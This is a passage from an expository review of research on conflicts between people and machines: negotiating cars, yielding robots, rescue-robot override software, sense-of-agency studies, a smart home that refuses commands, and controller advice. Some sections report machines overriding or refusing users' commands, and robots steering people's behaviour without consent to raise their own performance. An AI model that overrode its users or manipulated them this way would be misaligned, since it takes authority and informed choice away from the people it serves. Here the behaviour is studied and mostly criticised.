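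### Does yielding reward stubbornness?

All these designs let a person win by holding out, whether or not the person is right. People can learn to do this especially easily with the controller that responds to force, because pushing harder gets them a better result. Rothfuß's negotiating car carries the same risk.

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected people to trust a robot that had yielded to them, and so be more willing to follow it next time. They had 43 people do the online table task in two parts, and reset the robot's belief in between. The people who held out in the first part did come to trust the robot more, but only 13% of them switched in the second. This group also became more confident in their own ability, which the researchers attribute to having completed the task their own way.

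In another online experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to give way over the table, 79% refused again in the hallway. One wrote that the robot would eventually move, "so I stood my ground". Comments like this one suggest that the robot's yielding had taught some of them to wait, though some may have been stubborn in both tasks. Behaviour in the first task explained only about 12% of the variation in the second.

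If so, the one-step calculation leaves out some of what the robot loses by yielding. With the earlier values, a robot that always yields to one person forgoes 5 points on every task. If it could change that person's habits for good by insisting once for six rounds, losing 12 points, it would gain more than it lost by the third task. Nikolaidis and colleagues reply that a person may stop trusting or using a robot that won't give way. In their pilot studies, several people wanted to impose their preferences and were reluctant to work again with a robot that didn't adapt. The robot would lose far more than 5 points if the person stopped using it, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show how often that happens.

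People who hold out sometimes have a good reason. Some participants who had switched in the table task refused to switch in the hallway because they were already walking on the right, where they thought people should walk. In the bounded-memory model, this counts as low adaptability, with no distinction between a person who knows something the robot doesn't and a person who just wants to win. A robot that punished stubbornness would punish both, so a designer who wants to discourage bluffing first needs a way to find out why the person is holding out.

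Estimates of adaptability or stubbornness can also go out of date because the robot's behaviour changes the person's. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, calls a similar difficulty in shared control a chicken-and-egg problem, because engineers need to know the person's objectives to design the machine, but those objectives change once the machine is there. Varga's controller therefore re-estimates the objectives during the task. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between assumed and actual behaviour may reduce the person's authority as well as affect performance.

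### Persuasion and consent

A robot that pushes the table clockwise to see whether the person will give in is trying to change their behaviour without asking. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) defines this kind of influence as a robot increasing its own performance while "manipulating the human's behavior". One of its examples is a car that merges into a driver's lane to make the driver more cautious.

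People who end up agreeing with a robot haven't necessarily consented to its influence. Mahmud and colleagues' simulated people end up preferring the robot's gap, but only because the robot has already led them most of the way there. Nikolaidis and colleagues also suggest studying whether people become more adaptable when they lose confidence, which researchers could cause by limiting explanations or staging failures. This experiment would be reasonable if participants were told about it afterwards, but a product that undermined its users' confidence to make them easier to guide would be hard to defend.

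One remedy is for the robot to ask openly. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' study of verbal communication, 151 people did the table task online with one of three robots. A silent robot persuaded 60% of its partners to switch. A robot that could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" persuaded 79%, but the increase was not significant. A robot that could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise" persuaded everyone, and people trusted it about as much as the silent one.

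People were more suspicious of the claim to know best. One participant commented, "he thinks that he knows better than me". Leaving out "I think" didn't help significantly. Neither version gave a reason, and the participants couldn't check the claim. The robot could have said that its sensor needed to face the door, which a person standing next to it could verify. The direct request gave no reason either, so everyone's compliance with it shows willingness to cooperate more than informed agreement.

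*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes a more general safeguard: at key points, the person guides or approves what the robot learns about them. This can protect the person's autonomy, but it slows the robot down, and people's feedback may be inconsistent. This safeguard would suit a hospital robot that walks with the same patient every day, since the patient could decide beforehand how firmly the robot may steer. A first encounter would be much less suitable, because the robot would be learning about the person during the disagreement.

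Even a person who has agreed in advance may underestimate the robot's influence. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, 2025) examines whether people can be informed well enough to consent to robots that imitate human social behaviour. For example, a robot that hesitates before acting gives people time to react, but it may also trigger their social instincts. Some participants in the verbal study spoke of the robot as if it were a person, and one said that "he wanted to be in control". Someone who sees the robot this way may yield out of politeness, which the bounded-memory model would record as adaptability.

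## Simulator experiments comparing who has the last word

In the robot arm trials, neither bottle was better, so it didn't matter who was right. In Rothfuß's simulator experiments, by contrast, a bad choice loses time or causes a collision. Before building the machines, Rothfuß checked whether people concede the way the two bargaining models assume.

### How people concede

The study took place in early summer 2020, when pandemic rules in Germany made it impossible to bring pairs of people together, so participants bargained with a program they received by email. Each round showed four buttons, marked with the points they were worth to the participant, from 1 to 7. The program had its own hidden points for the same buttons. The two sides had 12 seconds to agree on a button. They could offer more buttons but not withdraw any, and the participant scored only if they agreed. Rothfuß excluded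 three of the 27 participants because they didn't try for the highest score.

Both models reproduced the timing of people's offers well. Rothfuß measured the largest gap between the model's timing and the person's in each round, and these gaps averaged about 0.42 seconds for both models. Rothfuß considers this within human reaction time and concludes that both models are suitable for describing human concessions.

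The evidence for that is thin. The averages come from the 62 rounds in which someone conceded at least twice, although each of the 24 people played 24 rounds in that part of the study. A round with four buttons allows at most three concessions, so each fit uses only two or three points. The war of attrition's cost curve has two adjustable numbers and can often pass exactly through two points. The negotiation model has only one, so its small average error is slightly stronger evidence, but in its worst round it was wrong by 7.3 seconds.

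A single cost curve fits less well when it has to cover more rounds. When Rothfuß gave each person one curve per type of round, the average error was 0.67 seconds. It rose to 3.6 seconds with one curve per person for all types of round, and to 4.4 with one curve for everybody, which is all a car would have when it meets a new driver. For comparison, predicting every concession at the six-second mark could never be wrong by more than six seconds. Rothfuß suggests that a machine should adapt to the individual, which seems right given that people's concession rates ranged from 0.001 to 2.8. If the buttons are worth 7, 5, 3 and 1 points, the negotiation model predicts that a person with the highest rate will offer the 5-point button after 0.6 seconds, while one with the lowest rate will wait until the deadline.

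At least five people made their second offer only in the last second. Rothfuß takes this as a sign that the study hadn't encouraged everyone to weigh the points, but waiting didn't lower a person's score. In the simplest type of round, the program's points ran in the opposite order to the person's, and the program offered the person's 3-point button after four seconds and the 5-point button after eight. A person who picked the 5-point button got 5 points whether they did so after one second or after eleven. Late offers were therefore sensible, and they are weak evidence of how much the person cared. This is a problem for both models, which use the time someone holds out to measure how much they have to lose.

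In another part of the study, people could signal the strength of a preference directly by clicking a button two or three times, for which they lost one or two points. A quarter of them never did.

### Choosing a turn in nine seconds

In the driving experiment, 33 people used the simulator from the first section. They tried to drive from one corner of a grid of 12 by 8 junctions to the opposite corner as quickly as possible. As in the opening example, only the driver could be sure of the traffic at the next junction, and only the car knew the traffic beyond it.

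Before each junction, the driver had three seconds to look at the traffic and then picked a direction on the touchscreen. The car immediately displayed its own choice. If the choices differed, both driver and car could propose other directions until time ran out after nine seconds. Rothfuß made the driver choose first because many people in the email study had merely reacted to the program shortly before the deadline.

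Each person drove with four designs. The human-led car proposed a direction but always accepted the driver's. The machine-led car always followed its own choice. The negotiating car conceded on the timetable described two sections earlier and followed the driver if the two hadn't agreed by the deadline. The fourth car used the war of attrition and followed its own choice at the deadline. Rothfuß varied the order of the designs, rotated the grid each time so that drivers wouldn't recognise it, and didn't tell them which design they had.

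Drivers lost less time with either bargaining car than with either fixed leader. They also found the bargaining cars more satisfying, reliable and intuitive, but the human-led car the most transparent. Rothfuß checked these differences with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the results together and tests whether some groups rank higher than others. Its statistic, *H*, is larger when the groups' ranks differ more. A difference counts as significant if *H* is above 3.84 for two groups or 7.81 for four. If every drive with a bargaining car had had less delay than every drive with a fixed leader, *H* for travel delay would have been about 98.

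| Measure | *H*, bargaining cars against fixed leaders | *H*, all four designs | Which designs did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel delay | 72.1 | 64.8 | Both bargaining cars, against both leaders |
| Satisfaction | 83.8 | 84.8 | Both bargaining cars, against both leaders |
| Perceived reliability | 52.5 | 52.7 | Both bargaining cars, against both leaders |
| Intuitiveness | 24.2 | 24.9 | Both bargaining cars, against both leaders |
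| Transparency | 7.6 | 11.4 | Human-led car, against both bargaining cars |

Drivers called the machine-led car "too dominant" and "unresponsive to suggestions", and criticised the human-led car for "taking no responsibility". They mentioned the bargaining cars' "will to compromise" and "good proposals".

The machine-led car didn't score detectably higher on transparency than the bargaining cars, although its rule was the simplest. Rothfuß infers that full automation doesn't necessarily make a machine's behaviour clear to people.

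### A task that suits bargaining

Rothfuß built the task so that neither the driver nor the car would always choose better. This fairly tests whether bargaining can combine what two partners know, but it can't show how often real partners are so evenly matched. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports a large meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI often made worse decisions than the better of the two alone.

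How the arrangements compared in the simulator depended on how often the car had false data. Its data about the traffic immediately ahead was wrong at 21 of the 92 junctions Rothfuß classified, and at 6 of the 17 on the fastest route. A real car has cameras and would rarely fail to detect a truck in front of it. Better data would help the machine-led car most, because it had nobody to correct its errors.

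The disagreements also suited bargaining. The driver and the car preferred different directions at 62 junctions. At 33 of these, one partner stood to lose less than four seconds by giving way, while the other stood to lose at least eleven. As the section on negotiation models showed, such lopsided disputes end quickly, and bargaining has its largest advantage over a fixed leader in them. The advantage would be smaller if, in most disagreements on real roads, both partners had strong preferences or both had weak ones.

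The experiment also lacked an important comparison with a human-led car that showed how much time its preferred direction would save. The human-led car it tested showed only which direction it preferred, while a bargaining car hinted at the time saved by how long it held out. If the human-led car's display had read "Truck beyond the junction: 29 seconds", a driver who could see a van on the left, which causes a delay of 7 seconds, would have known without any bargaining that left was still 22 seconds faster.

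Rothfuß left out decision support because the driver could already see the options, so the situations weren't unclear enough for it to help. But the driver didn't know about the truck, which determined which option was better. The experiment therefore shows that bargaining works better than a human leader who receives only a suggestion. A human leader who also receives the reason might do as well as the bargaining pair while keeping the last word.

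The order of the choices may matter too. In the road-traffic study that Söffker and Shyshova report, letting the AI go first reduced errors by 9 to 12 percentage points at every time limit for which they compare the two orders. The task was to recognise objects, so the figures may not apply to choosing routes. Still, a driver who has already tapped "straight on" may want to defend that choice, and the human-led car might have done better if it had proposed first. Rothfuß says having the machine propose first may be preferable outside the experiment.

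### What the drivers were rating

After each junction, the screen showed how much time the chosen direction had lost compared with the best one, along with the total so far. The more time drivers lost, the less satisfied they tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.81. Rothfuß concludes that people prefer to cooperate with a machine as equals, but drivers may have liked the bargaining cars because they could see that they were losing little time. The ratings can't separate these two explanations. An experiment could do so by hiding the time lost, or by making all four cars lose the same amount.

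The secrecy about the designs probably also lowered the machine-led car's ratings. Its touchscreen kept accepting the driver's offers for nine seconds although none of them could have any effect, so "unresponsive" is a fair description. A machine-led car that simply announced "Turning left, truck ahead" might have annoyed people less. The trust ratings of the insistent robot arm had a similar weakness.

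### Problems with the statistics

The Kruskal-Wallis test assumes that the groups are independent, but the same 33 people drove all four cars, so the test treats their 132 drives as if they came from 132 different people. The Friedman test, which compares each person's own results across the four cars, would have suited the design better.

The mistake probably didn't create the main result. People who are good at the task tend to do well with every car, and a test that ignores this is usually less likely to detect a real difference. The *H* values are also far above the threshold. The mistake matters more where Rothfuß found no difference, because a better test might have detected one.

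One of the *H* values for travel delay must be wrong. *H* measures how far the groups' average ranks lie from the overall average, so splitting two groups into four cannot lower it if the data are the same. *H* follows this rule for the four questionnaire items, but falls from 72.1 to 64.8 for travel delay. Both values are large enough that correcting either would not change the conclusion, but it would be good to know which drives went into each.

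Rothfuß is also inconsistent about whether the two leaders performed equally well. The table of results gives p = 0.042 for the difference between them, and Rothfuß counts this as significant at the 5% level in the results section. But in the discussion, Rothfuß states that the two didn't differ significantly and uses this to argue that the machine-led car was a fair opponent. If they did differ, one leader had the harder job, and part of the bargaining cars' advantage over that leader reflects how Rothfuß set up the traffic.

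### Opposite defaults, similar results

The two bargaining cars had opposite rules for who wins when time runs out, yet Rothfuß found no detectable difference between them on any measure. This is perhaps the most useful result for a designer, because if the rule doesn't affect performance, the designer can give the human the last word, as the law generally requires, and keep the benefits of bargaining.

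The lack of a significant difference between the two cars isn't strong evidence that the defaults are equivalent. The table gives p = 1 for every comparison between them, which suggests that Rothfuß multiplied the p-values by six to correct for six comparisons and capped them at 1. Any original value above 0.17 would then appear as 1, including some low enough to hint at a real difference. The cars also conceded by different formulas, so a disadvantage of one car's formula could have offset an advantage of its default.

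The default may have applied too rarely to matter. If most disputes ended before the deadline, the two cars would have behaved much alike. Rothfuß had recommended that experiments record how often each side concedes, but the driving results include neither this nor the number of disputes that reached the deadline. Those two counts would show whether the default is harmless or was just rarely applied.

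Drivers also had little chance to learn the default, because nobody told them the rule and the fastest route takes about six minutes. A commuter who used the negotiating car every day would learn it within a week or so, and might then hold out more, as the negotiation models predict.

### Fighting over a rescue robot

Rothfuß also worked with the Extreme Robotics Lab at the University of Birmingham to study a different kind of decision conflict, in which the operator of a remote robot and the robot's software disagree about which of them should drive. Ten experienced robot operators, nine of them men, took a simulated robot through a disaster site. The robot could drive itself, or the operator could steer it with a joypad. Each operator completed the course twice, once with software that overrode them and once with software that negotiated with them.

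The overriding software came from *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*. It compares the robot's movement with what an expert planner would choose, and switches who is driving when the difference is too large. The operator can switch back by pressing a button, but the software may then switch again. The negotiating version used the same comparison but had to propose a switch first, and the two sides then had four seconds to agree.

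Rothfuß created conflicts by placing two human victims off the planned route. Operators were told to inspect each victim by driving to the three red balls nearby. The software had no information about the victims, so it treated the detour as bad driving and tried to take over. Its model left out something the person cared about, much like the robot that lacked information about the hospital appointments. The robot's sensors also couldn't detect some boxes near the victims, which the operator could see on camera.

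| Average per operator | Overriding | Negotiating |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 238.4 s | 231.4 s |
| Collisions | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Workload score | 51.7 | 38.8 |
| Conflicts or successful negotiations | 8.7 | 7.1 |

The workload score comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Rothfuß ran no significance tests because the sample was so small, but lists every operator's results. A paired t-test on those results, which compares each operator's two runs, gives a p-value of about 0.15 for time and 0.08 for workload, so either difference could well be due to chance. The evidence on collisions is stronger. Seven operators had fewer collisions when negotiating, three had the same number and none had more. If the software made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur about 1.6% of the time. The experiment had four measures, though, so the chance that at least one would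 give such a result is somewhat higher.

The timing of the collisions is even stronger evidence. With the overriding software, 12 of the 18 collisions occurred during conflicts over control, while only 1 of the 8 collisions with the negotiating software occurred during a negotiation. That leaves 6 collisions outside disputes with the overriding software and 7 with the negotiating software, so the whole difference comes from collisions during disputes. Operators disagreed with the negotiating software nearly as often as with the overriding software (71 negotiations against 87 conflicts), but control of the robot didn't keep switching while they negotiated. Rothfuß explains that operators who were fighting for control couldn't concentrate on avoiding obstacles, and that the robot sometimes moved in ways they didn't want.

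It is unclear how much of this is due to negotiation, because the negotiating software also yielded much more readily. It assigns the current driver a value of 1 − *g*, where *g* is the robot's deviation from the planner's movement on a scale from 0 to 1, and always assigns the other driver 0.8, so the gap between the two values can never exceed 0.8. Under the negotiation model's timetable, a side with a gap below 1 always concedes before the deadline, so an operator who held out for four seconds was certain to win. The overriding software, by contrast, could take control at any time.

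In the conflicts over the victims, yielding was also right, because the operators were doing what Rothfuß had told them. The experiment shows how much damage a machine can do by insisting when it is wrong and the person can resist. It doesn't show what happens when the operator strays off course by mistake and the machine is right, a case in which a machine that always yields within four seconds would do worse.

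Most of the operators preferred the negotiating version, and eight of the ten found the overriding software more intrusive. This may be partly because it announced each takeover with the alarm that aircraft use when the autopilot disconnects, which could also raise workload scores. By contrast, one operator said it was possible to miss a negotiation while concentrating on the task, and one suggested adding a beep.

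At least four operators wanted to take control instantly, without negotiating, but didn't want the robot to have the same right. The formula shows why the wait might have irritated them. Suppose the robot is driving perfectly and the operator asks to take over. The software calculates a gap of 0.2 in favour of carrying on. If it concedes at the average human rate of 0.2, it holds out for 2.9 of the four seconds, even though it will always yield in the end. That is a long wait for an operator who has just seen a box that the sensors missed.

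These operators were asking for a design that Rothfuß didn't test, in which only the software has to ask. The experiment also didn't include a robot that switches control between the person and the software only when the operator orders it. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* had already found that such robots navigate better than robots that a person steers all the time. Such a robot would quite possibly have matched the negotiating version too, since the person was right in the disputes that mattered most.

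Other operators wanted fewer negotiations. They asked for a robot that could recognize when they were looking for the balls, or one that let them report what they were doing. A single message ("inspecting a victim") would have removed the cause of most of the disputes. Without it, the same dispute came up several times, and the operator prevailed each time.

### Later work

Rothfus, Worner and colleagues (2023) published the driving experiment in a journal as *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism and Autonomy*, and describe it as a first experimental evaluation. The title is bolder than the abstract, which fits the evidence better. In the abstract, they write that the results "indicate an added value" and that designing machines as equal partners "may be beneficial".

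The Karlsruhe group has since moved from choosing between options to agreeing on a path. Schneider, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid*, consider a powered device that helps people with limited mobility get out of bed. The person and the device may prefer different movements, and a fixed leader suits neither the person's needs nor the device's safety limits. Based on simulations, the researchers report that people would need less effort to communicate the movement they want through negotiation than through a method in which their force bends the planned path. No patients have tried the device, as with the group's earlier robot for walking with hospital patients.

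*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of steering a telepresence robot, which lets a user move around a distant place. In one, the robot drove itself while the user influenced its path. In the other, the user switched between driving and letting the robot drive. The researchers expected the first to be less work, but in two studies with 20 people each they found no significant reduction in workload, and the two versions were about equally efficient. The robot never took control from the user in either version. The lower workload in the rescue experiment may therefore have come from ending the fights over control, and sharing control more closely may help little when the robot never starts such fights.

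None of these later studies repeats the four-car comparison with new drivers, so the evidence for bargaining at a junction still comes from the 33 people who drove through the Karlsruhe grid.

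## How insisting and yielding affect trust and the sense of control

Rothfuß asked drivers how satisfying and reliable each car was, but not whether they felt in control. That feeling could affect safety as well as comfort. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* links the sense of control to how responsible people feel for an outcome. It also mentions a theory that operators who lose the sense of control over an automated system perform worse when the system fails and they have to take over. If the theory is right, drivers whose car often overrules them may be less able to take over when its sensors fail.

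### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure the sense of control is to ask people how strongly they felt they caused an outcome. But their answers may reflect what they know rather than what they felt. For example, people who watched an autopilot make a turn may report little control because they know they didn't cause it, regardless of how it felt.

Psychologists therefore often use an indirect measure called *intentional binding*. People tend to judge the interval between their own action and its effect as shorter than an equal interval between two events they only observe. If a one-second delay seems to last 0.9 seconds after a person's own keypress and a full second when they only watch, the binding is 0.1 seconds. Many researchers treat more binding as a sign of a stronger sense of control.

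In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, steered an aircraft around other traffic. The computer always pointed out the traffic. In the least automated condition, the participant then chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In the other three conditions, the computer did the first, the first two or all three of these steps. A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the last step to show whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated this delay after each of the nine trials in a condition. After the ninth, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

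The ratings fell and the estimated delays grew longer with each step the computer took over. Participants pressed the same button in three of the four conditions, yet they felt less in control when the computer had chosen the heading. The computer never acted against anyone's command, so people can apparently lose some of their sense of control without being overruled. For example, a driver who approves every turn the car proposes may not feel in control of the driving, despite having full authority. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* argues that designers should consider this especially where the person supervising the machine is responsible for its failures.

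### Does binding measure control?

Another review, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, concludes from Berberian and colleagues' experiment that automation changes how people perceive cause and effect, not only how they describe their own part. This conclusion depends on the time estimates, which are harder to interpret than the ratings. In the fully automatic condition, participants had no button to press and judged the delay from a light instead. Participants also had less to do as automation increased, and people with less to do may pay more attention to passing time. The level of automation did not significantly affect the estimates at the shortest delay.

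Berberian and colleagues report an average within-person correlation of −0.84 between the estimates and the ratings. But each correlation uses only four points, one per condition. Two measures that both change steadily with automation will usually correlate strongly across four points, even if they measure different things.

Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, tested whether binding depends on control or only on having acted. In their first experiment, 40 people either pressed a key that changed a shape's colour or watched a shape appear and change colour by itself. They then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay before the colour change had lasted. They underestimated the delay by 149 milliseconds after pressing the key and by 79 milliseconds after only watching. This larger underestimate after acting is the usual binding effect.

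In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In one, the shape changed colour only after the keypress. In the other, it had already been changing colour at random, so the last change seemed unrelated to the key. People rated their control at 79 out of 100 in the first condition and 26 in the second, but underestimated the delay by similar amounts, 131 and 143 milliseconds. The researchers calculated that these results were about seven times as likely if control had no effect on the estimates as if it had an effect of the size that earlier studies suggest.

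Other papers also question whether intentional binding measures the sense of agency. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* reports equally strong binding in virtual reality whether or not people acted, as long as they perceived the same thing. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) state their conclusion in their title, *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*. By contrast, *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a review of behavioural and brain-imaging studies, calls binding a reliable measure of the sense of agency. Both sides may be partly right, because an effect can appear reliably across experiments and still come from something other than control.

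If binding and ratings measured the same thing, people who gave higher ratings should also show more binding. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found this relationship only at the shortest of three delays, and only when people moved by themselves. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no relationship, but it compared binding with a separate questionnaire, not with ratings of the task.

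Ratings are therefore the better evidence for now, but a high rating doesn't prove the person had any authority. When Gutzeit and colleagues let people choose which key to press, ratings rose by 13 points for the shapes that seemed to change colour anyway. A car could probably also make its driver feel more in control by offering choices that make no difference.

*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reports that operators' sense of control depends on how reliable the assistance is. An experiment that compares an insisting machine with a yielding one should therefore make both equally accurate.

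### A house that turns the light off again

Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, studied a machine that acts against people's commands. Participants used a computer or phone to move around a simulated living room and control its lamp, television, fan, air conditioner and blinds. In one scenario, the participant comes home on a summer afternoon and switches on the light. The house switches it off to save energy, then rejects the participant's second attempt to turn it on.

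A conflict counted as strong if the house did the exact opposite of what the user had asked, as with the light, and as weak if the house worked against the user's aim in another way. In one weak conflict, for example, the user turns off the light to take a nap, and the house rolls up the blinds. Participants in the low-conflict scenarios experienced at most one weak conflict, while those in the high-conflict scenarios experienced several conflicts. Everyone read beforehand that the house might not carry out some commands. After two short scenarios, they filled in a questionnaire about trust and whether they would want such a home.

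The researchers collected 324 responses, but their statistics correspond to 128 people, or about eight for each of the 16 versions of the house. Trust averaged 5.70 when conflict was intense and 6.30 otherwise (F(1,112) = 4.28, p = 0.04). This effect depended on how much the house did by itself (F(3,112) = 7.19, p < 0.001). *F* compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, so a larger value means a clearer difference.

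| What the house did | Average trust | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Only carried out commands | 6.71 | 3.93 |
| Gave information or suggestions | 5.12 | 3.75 |
| Proposed an action and waited for a yes | 6.35 | 4.43 |
| Acted without telling the user | 5.83 | 3.89 |

People had the least trust in the house that only gave suggestions, even though it left every decision to them. One version warned them about energy use every 30 seconds, which may have been annoying, but how often the house intervened had no significant effect on trust. Acceptance was highest for the house that proposed an action and waited for approval. Yielding is not enough to earn trust if the machine keeps making unwelcome comments, and a proposal that the user can answer with one click may be easier to tolerate.

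Halvachi and colleagues conclude that conflict does more damage when the house does more by itself. One of their results supports this. Trust in the house that acted without telling the user averaged 6.71 when conflict was mild and 5.83 overall, so if the groups were equal in size, it averaged about 4.95 when conflict was intense. That is a drop of about 1.8, while trust in the other three houses fell by only about 0.2 on average.

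However, the 6.71 comes from follow-up tests that are inconsistent with the main analysis. They give *F* values of 12.1 and 12.8 for the differences between the four houses under mild and intense conflict. With groups of equal size, the main analysis implies that these two values should average about 6.7. It is also unclear how a house that only carried out commands could have had an intense conflict with its user. The basic finding, that people trust a machine less when it works against them, is plausible, but someone should repeat the experiment before designers rely on the details.

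### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

While the smart-home participants only answered questions, Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, recorded what air traffic controllers did with a computer's advice. Controllers often distrust automated advice, possibly because the computer solves problems differently than they do. To test this, Westin showed controllers their own earlier solutions as if they came from the computer.

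Sixteen experienced air traffic controllers first worked through simulated traffic. They did not know that the same problem, two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other, came up four times. In a later session, the computer offered either the controller's own solution to this problem or a colleague's, which was also safe but took a different approach. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster, but still disagreed with them in 25% of cases.

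Westin then examined how consistently controllers solved the repeated problem. They usually kept to the same broad strategy, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but were less consistent about details such as the direction and size of the turn. A computer has to recommend an exact heading, so even one that copies a controller's strategy perfectly will sometimes recommend a turn that the controller wouldn't make that day.

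A person's refusal is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If drivers were like these controllers, a car that took every refusal as proof that its route was bad, or that the driver strongly preferred another, would be wrong about a quarter of the time. The robots of Milli and colleagues allow for human error when they infer what people want, but Rothfuß's models treat each side's preferences as fixed throughout a negotiation.

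Controllers' habits also depended on what the screen showed them. In another of Westin's experiments, nine trainees used two versions of a display. They understood one version better because it showed more about how the two aircraft's paths were related, and with it they more often changed an aircraft's speed instead of only its direction. Westin had recorded their earlier solutions with the other display, so those solutions may no longer have matched how they would solve the problem.

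Advice that matches a person's own style could reduce decision conflicts, but Westin warns that it can also increase acceptance and trust regardless of how good the advice is. This did no harm in the experiment because both solutions were safe. A driver might accept a car's routes more often if they matched the driver's own style, even if the routes were no better.

### Fighting a robot without knowing why

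If a machine has to insist, it helps if the person knows why. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, showed how easily people can miss the reason. They asked 13 people with experience of operating robots to drive a real robot vehicle by remote control, find a target and read the words on its two sides. While the operator was reading, the experimenters triggered a low-battery alert, and the robot began to drive back to base. Operators could stop it by moving the joystick, but it set off again whenever they let go.

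The 13 operators had trained for 20 minutes, had practised this emergency once and knew that they should let the robot return immediately. When the alert came, the battery icon turned orange, the label for the driving mode flashed twice, and the mission display changed to "Back to base". Nine operators nevertheless kept steering the robot back to the target. They said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they hadn't noticed any of the signals. The other four noticed the alert quickly and let it return.

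Eye tracking confirmed these accounts. None of the nine looked at the battery icon during the dispute, while all four of the others did. The nine spent 95% of the time looking at the camera picture, compared with 82% for the four. The nine also had heart rates about 17 beats a minute above resting, compared with 3 for the others.

Dehais and colleagues argue that the conflict narrowed people's attention. The nine operators who resisted did look at fewer parts of the screen once the conflict began, but even before it they had been looking at fewer parts than the other four, and their hearts had been beating faster. So narrow attention may have been as much a cause of the conflict as a result of it. With only 13 operators in the sample, the true share who resist could also be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

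These operators agreed with the robot about what to do when the battery is low, but they didn't know it was low, and the robot insisted without making that clear. Neither side could keep control, because the operators could always take the joystick and the robot could always set off again. Giving the robot more authority would have ended the struggle and saved the battery, but the operators still wouldn't have known why they had lost control and might have tried to fix the wrong problem.

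Adding alarms probably wouldn't help people who had already missed three signals. Dehais and colleagues instead suggest briefly removing the information the operator is staring at and showing an explanation in its place. Here, the words "Low battery, returning to base" might briefly replace the camera picture. They report that this has worked with pilots who persisted in a mistake. It would be riskier on a car's windscreen, because a driver can't safely lose sight of the road.

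### Tool or teammate?

The machine can instead explain itself aloud, but this can backfire. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether simulated street scenes contained a threat, with a robot partner that disagreed with them in most scenes. Some participants could ask the robot to justify itself in a scripted dialogue, and some also heard it think aloud. Others received only a single message about how it worked or a statement that it meant well. The researchers expected the dialogue and the thinking aloud to increase trust and willingness to compromise, but both made the collaboration worse.

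One proposed explanation is that people argue differently with a tool than with a teammate. When people see the machine as a tool, they disagree with it about evidence. For example, a person and an email filter may give different weight to spelling mistakes as a sign of fraud, and comparing the weights with the data can settle the matter. When people see the machine as a teammate, they also look for motives, and may decide that it is unhelpful or wants a role that belongs to a human. Their trust then depends on whether the machine seems sincere and well-meaning as well as on whether it is usually right. A human voice, a humanlike appearance and conversation encourage people to see the machine as a teammate.

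Some earlier results fit this theory. For example, people were suspicious of Nikolaidis and colleagues' table-turning robot when it claimed to know best. Matthews and colleagues also cite an air-traffic simulation in which people accepted more advice from artificial partners that were more humanlike but lower in rank. A talkative machine may therefore do well as a subordinate but badly when it insists.

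But Matthews and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they call the theory preliminary. People may have found listening to a robot that disagreed most of the time tiring, or the dialogue may have exposed weak reasoning. Thinking aloud has also improved cooperation in other experiments, though most of them used physical robots and involved less disagreement. An experiment could test the theory by having two machines give the same reason for the same refusal, one as a line of data and the other in conversation. If the theory is right, people should object more to the conversational version, and the difference should be largest among those who tend to treat machines as human.

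The theory gives another reason for the car at the junction to show "Truck ahead: 29 seconds" rather than say "I really think we should turn left".

*Learning from human-robot conflict*, a paper from Tufts University, argues that some low-level conflict can strengthen the relationship between people and robots. It criticizes how such conflicts often end, with the robot forcing its choice on the person or the person turning the robot off, and proposes that designers build in ways to compromise. This is a proposal rather than the result of a trial, and the experiment with the street scenes suggests that letting a robot argue its case doesn't necessarily lead to compromise.

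### What people say and what they do

Shan's (2021) master's thesis, *Human-Machine Interaction Design for Negotiation in Highly Automated Vehicles*, examined disputes over whether the driver or the car should be in control. Most of the people Shan interviewed wanted some autonomy, but only as long as safety was assured. Shan therefore designed a car that asks twice in a commanding tone and stresses the danger when safety is at stake. When only comfort is at stake, it asks once, in a friendly tone, and mentions the benefits. Drivers who follow its recommendations earn rewards such as parking discounts.

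This seems the reverse of Rothfuß's recommendation that the human should have the last word in serious decisions and the machine may have it in matters of comfort. Rothfuß was concerned with law and ethics, whereas Shan asked what drivers would like. The two are compatible if how strongly the car insists is separate from who makes the final decision. A car can insist strongly on a safety matter and still let the driver decide, and it can drop a suggestion about comfort after one polite request. Letting the car decide matters of comfort would be legally easier, but drivers may resent it more, because they know their own comfort better than the car does.

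However, interviews may be a poor guide to what drivers will do. Westin told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a human and some from a computer. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but their behaviour in the simulator showed no such preference. Five people are too few to rule out a small effect on behaviour.

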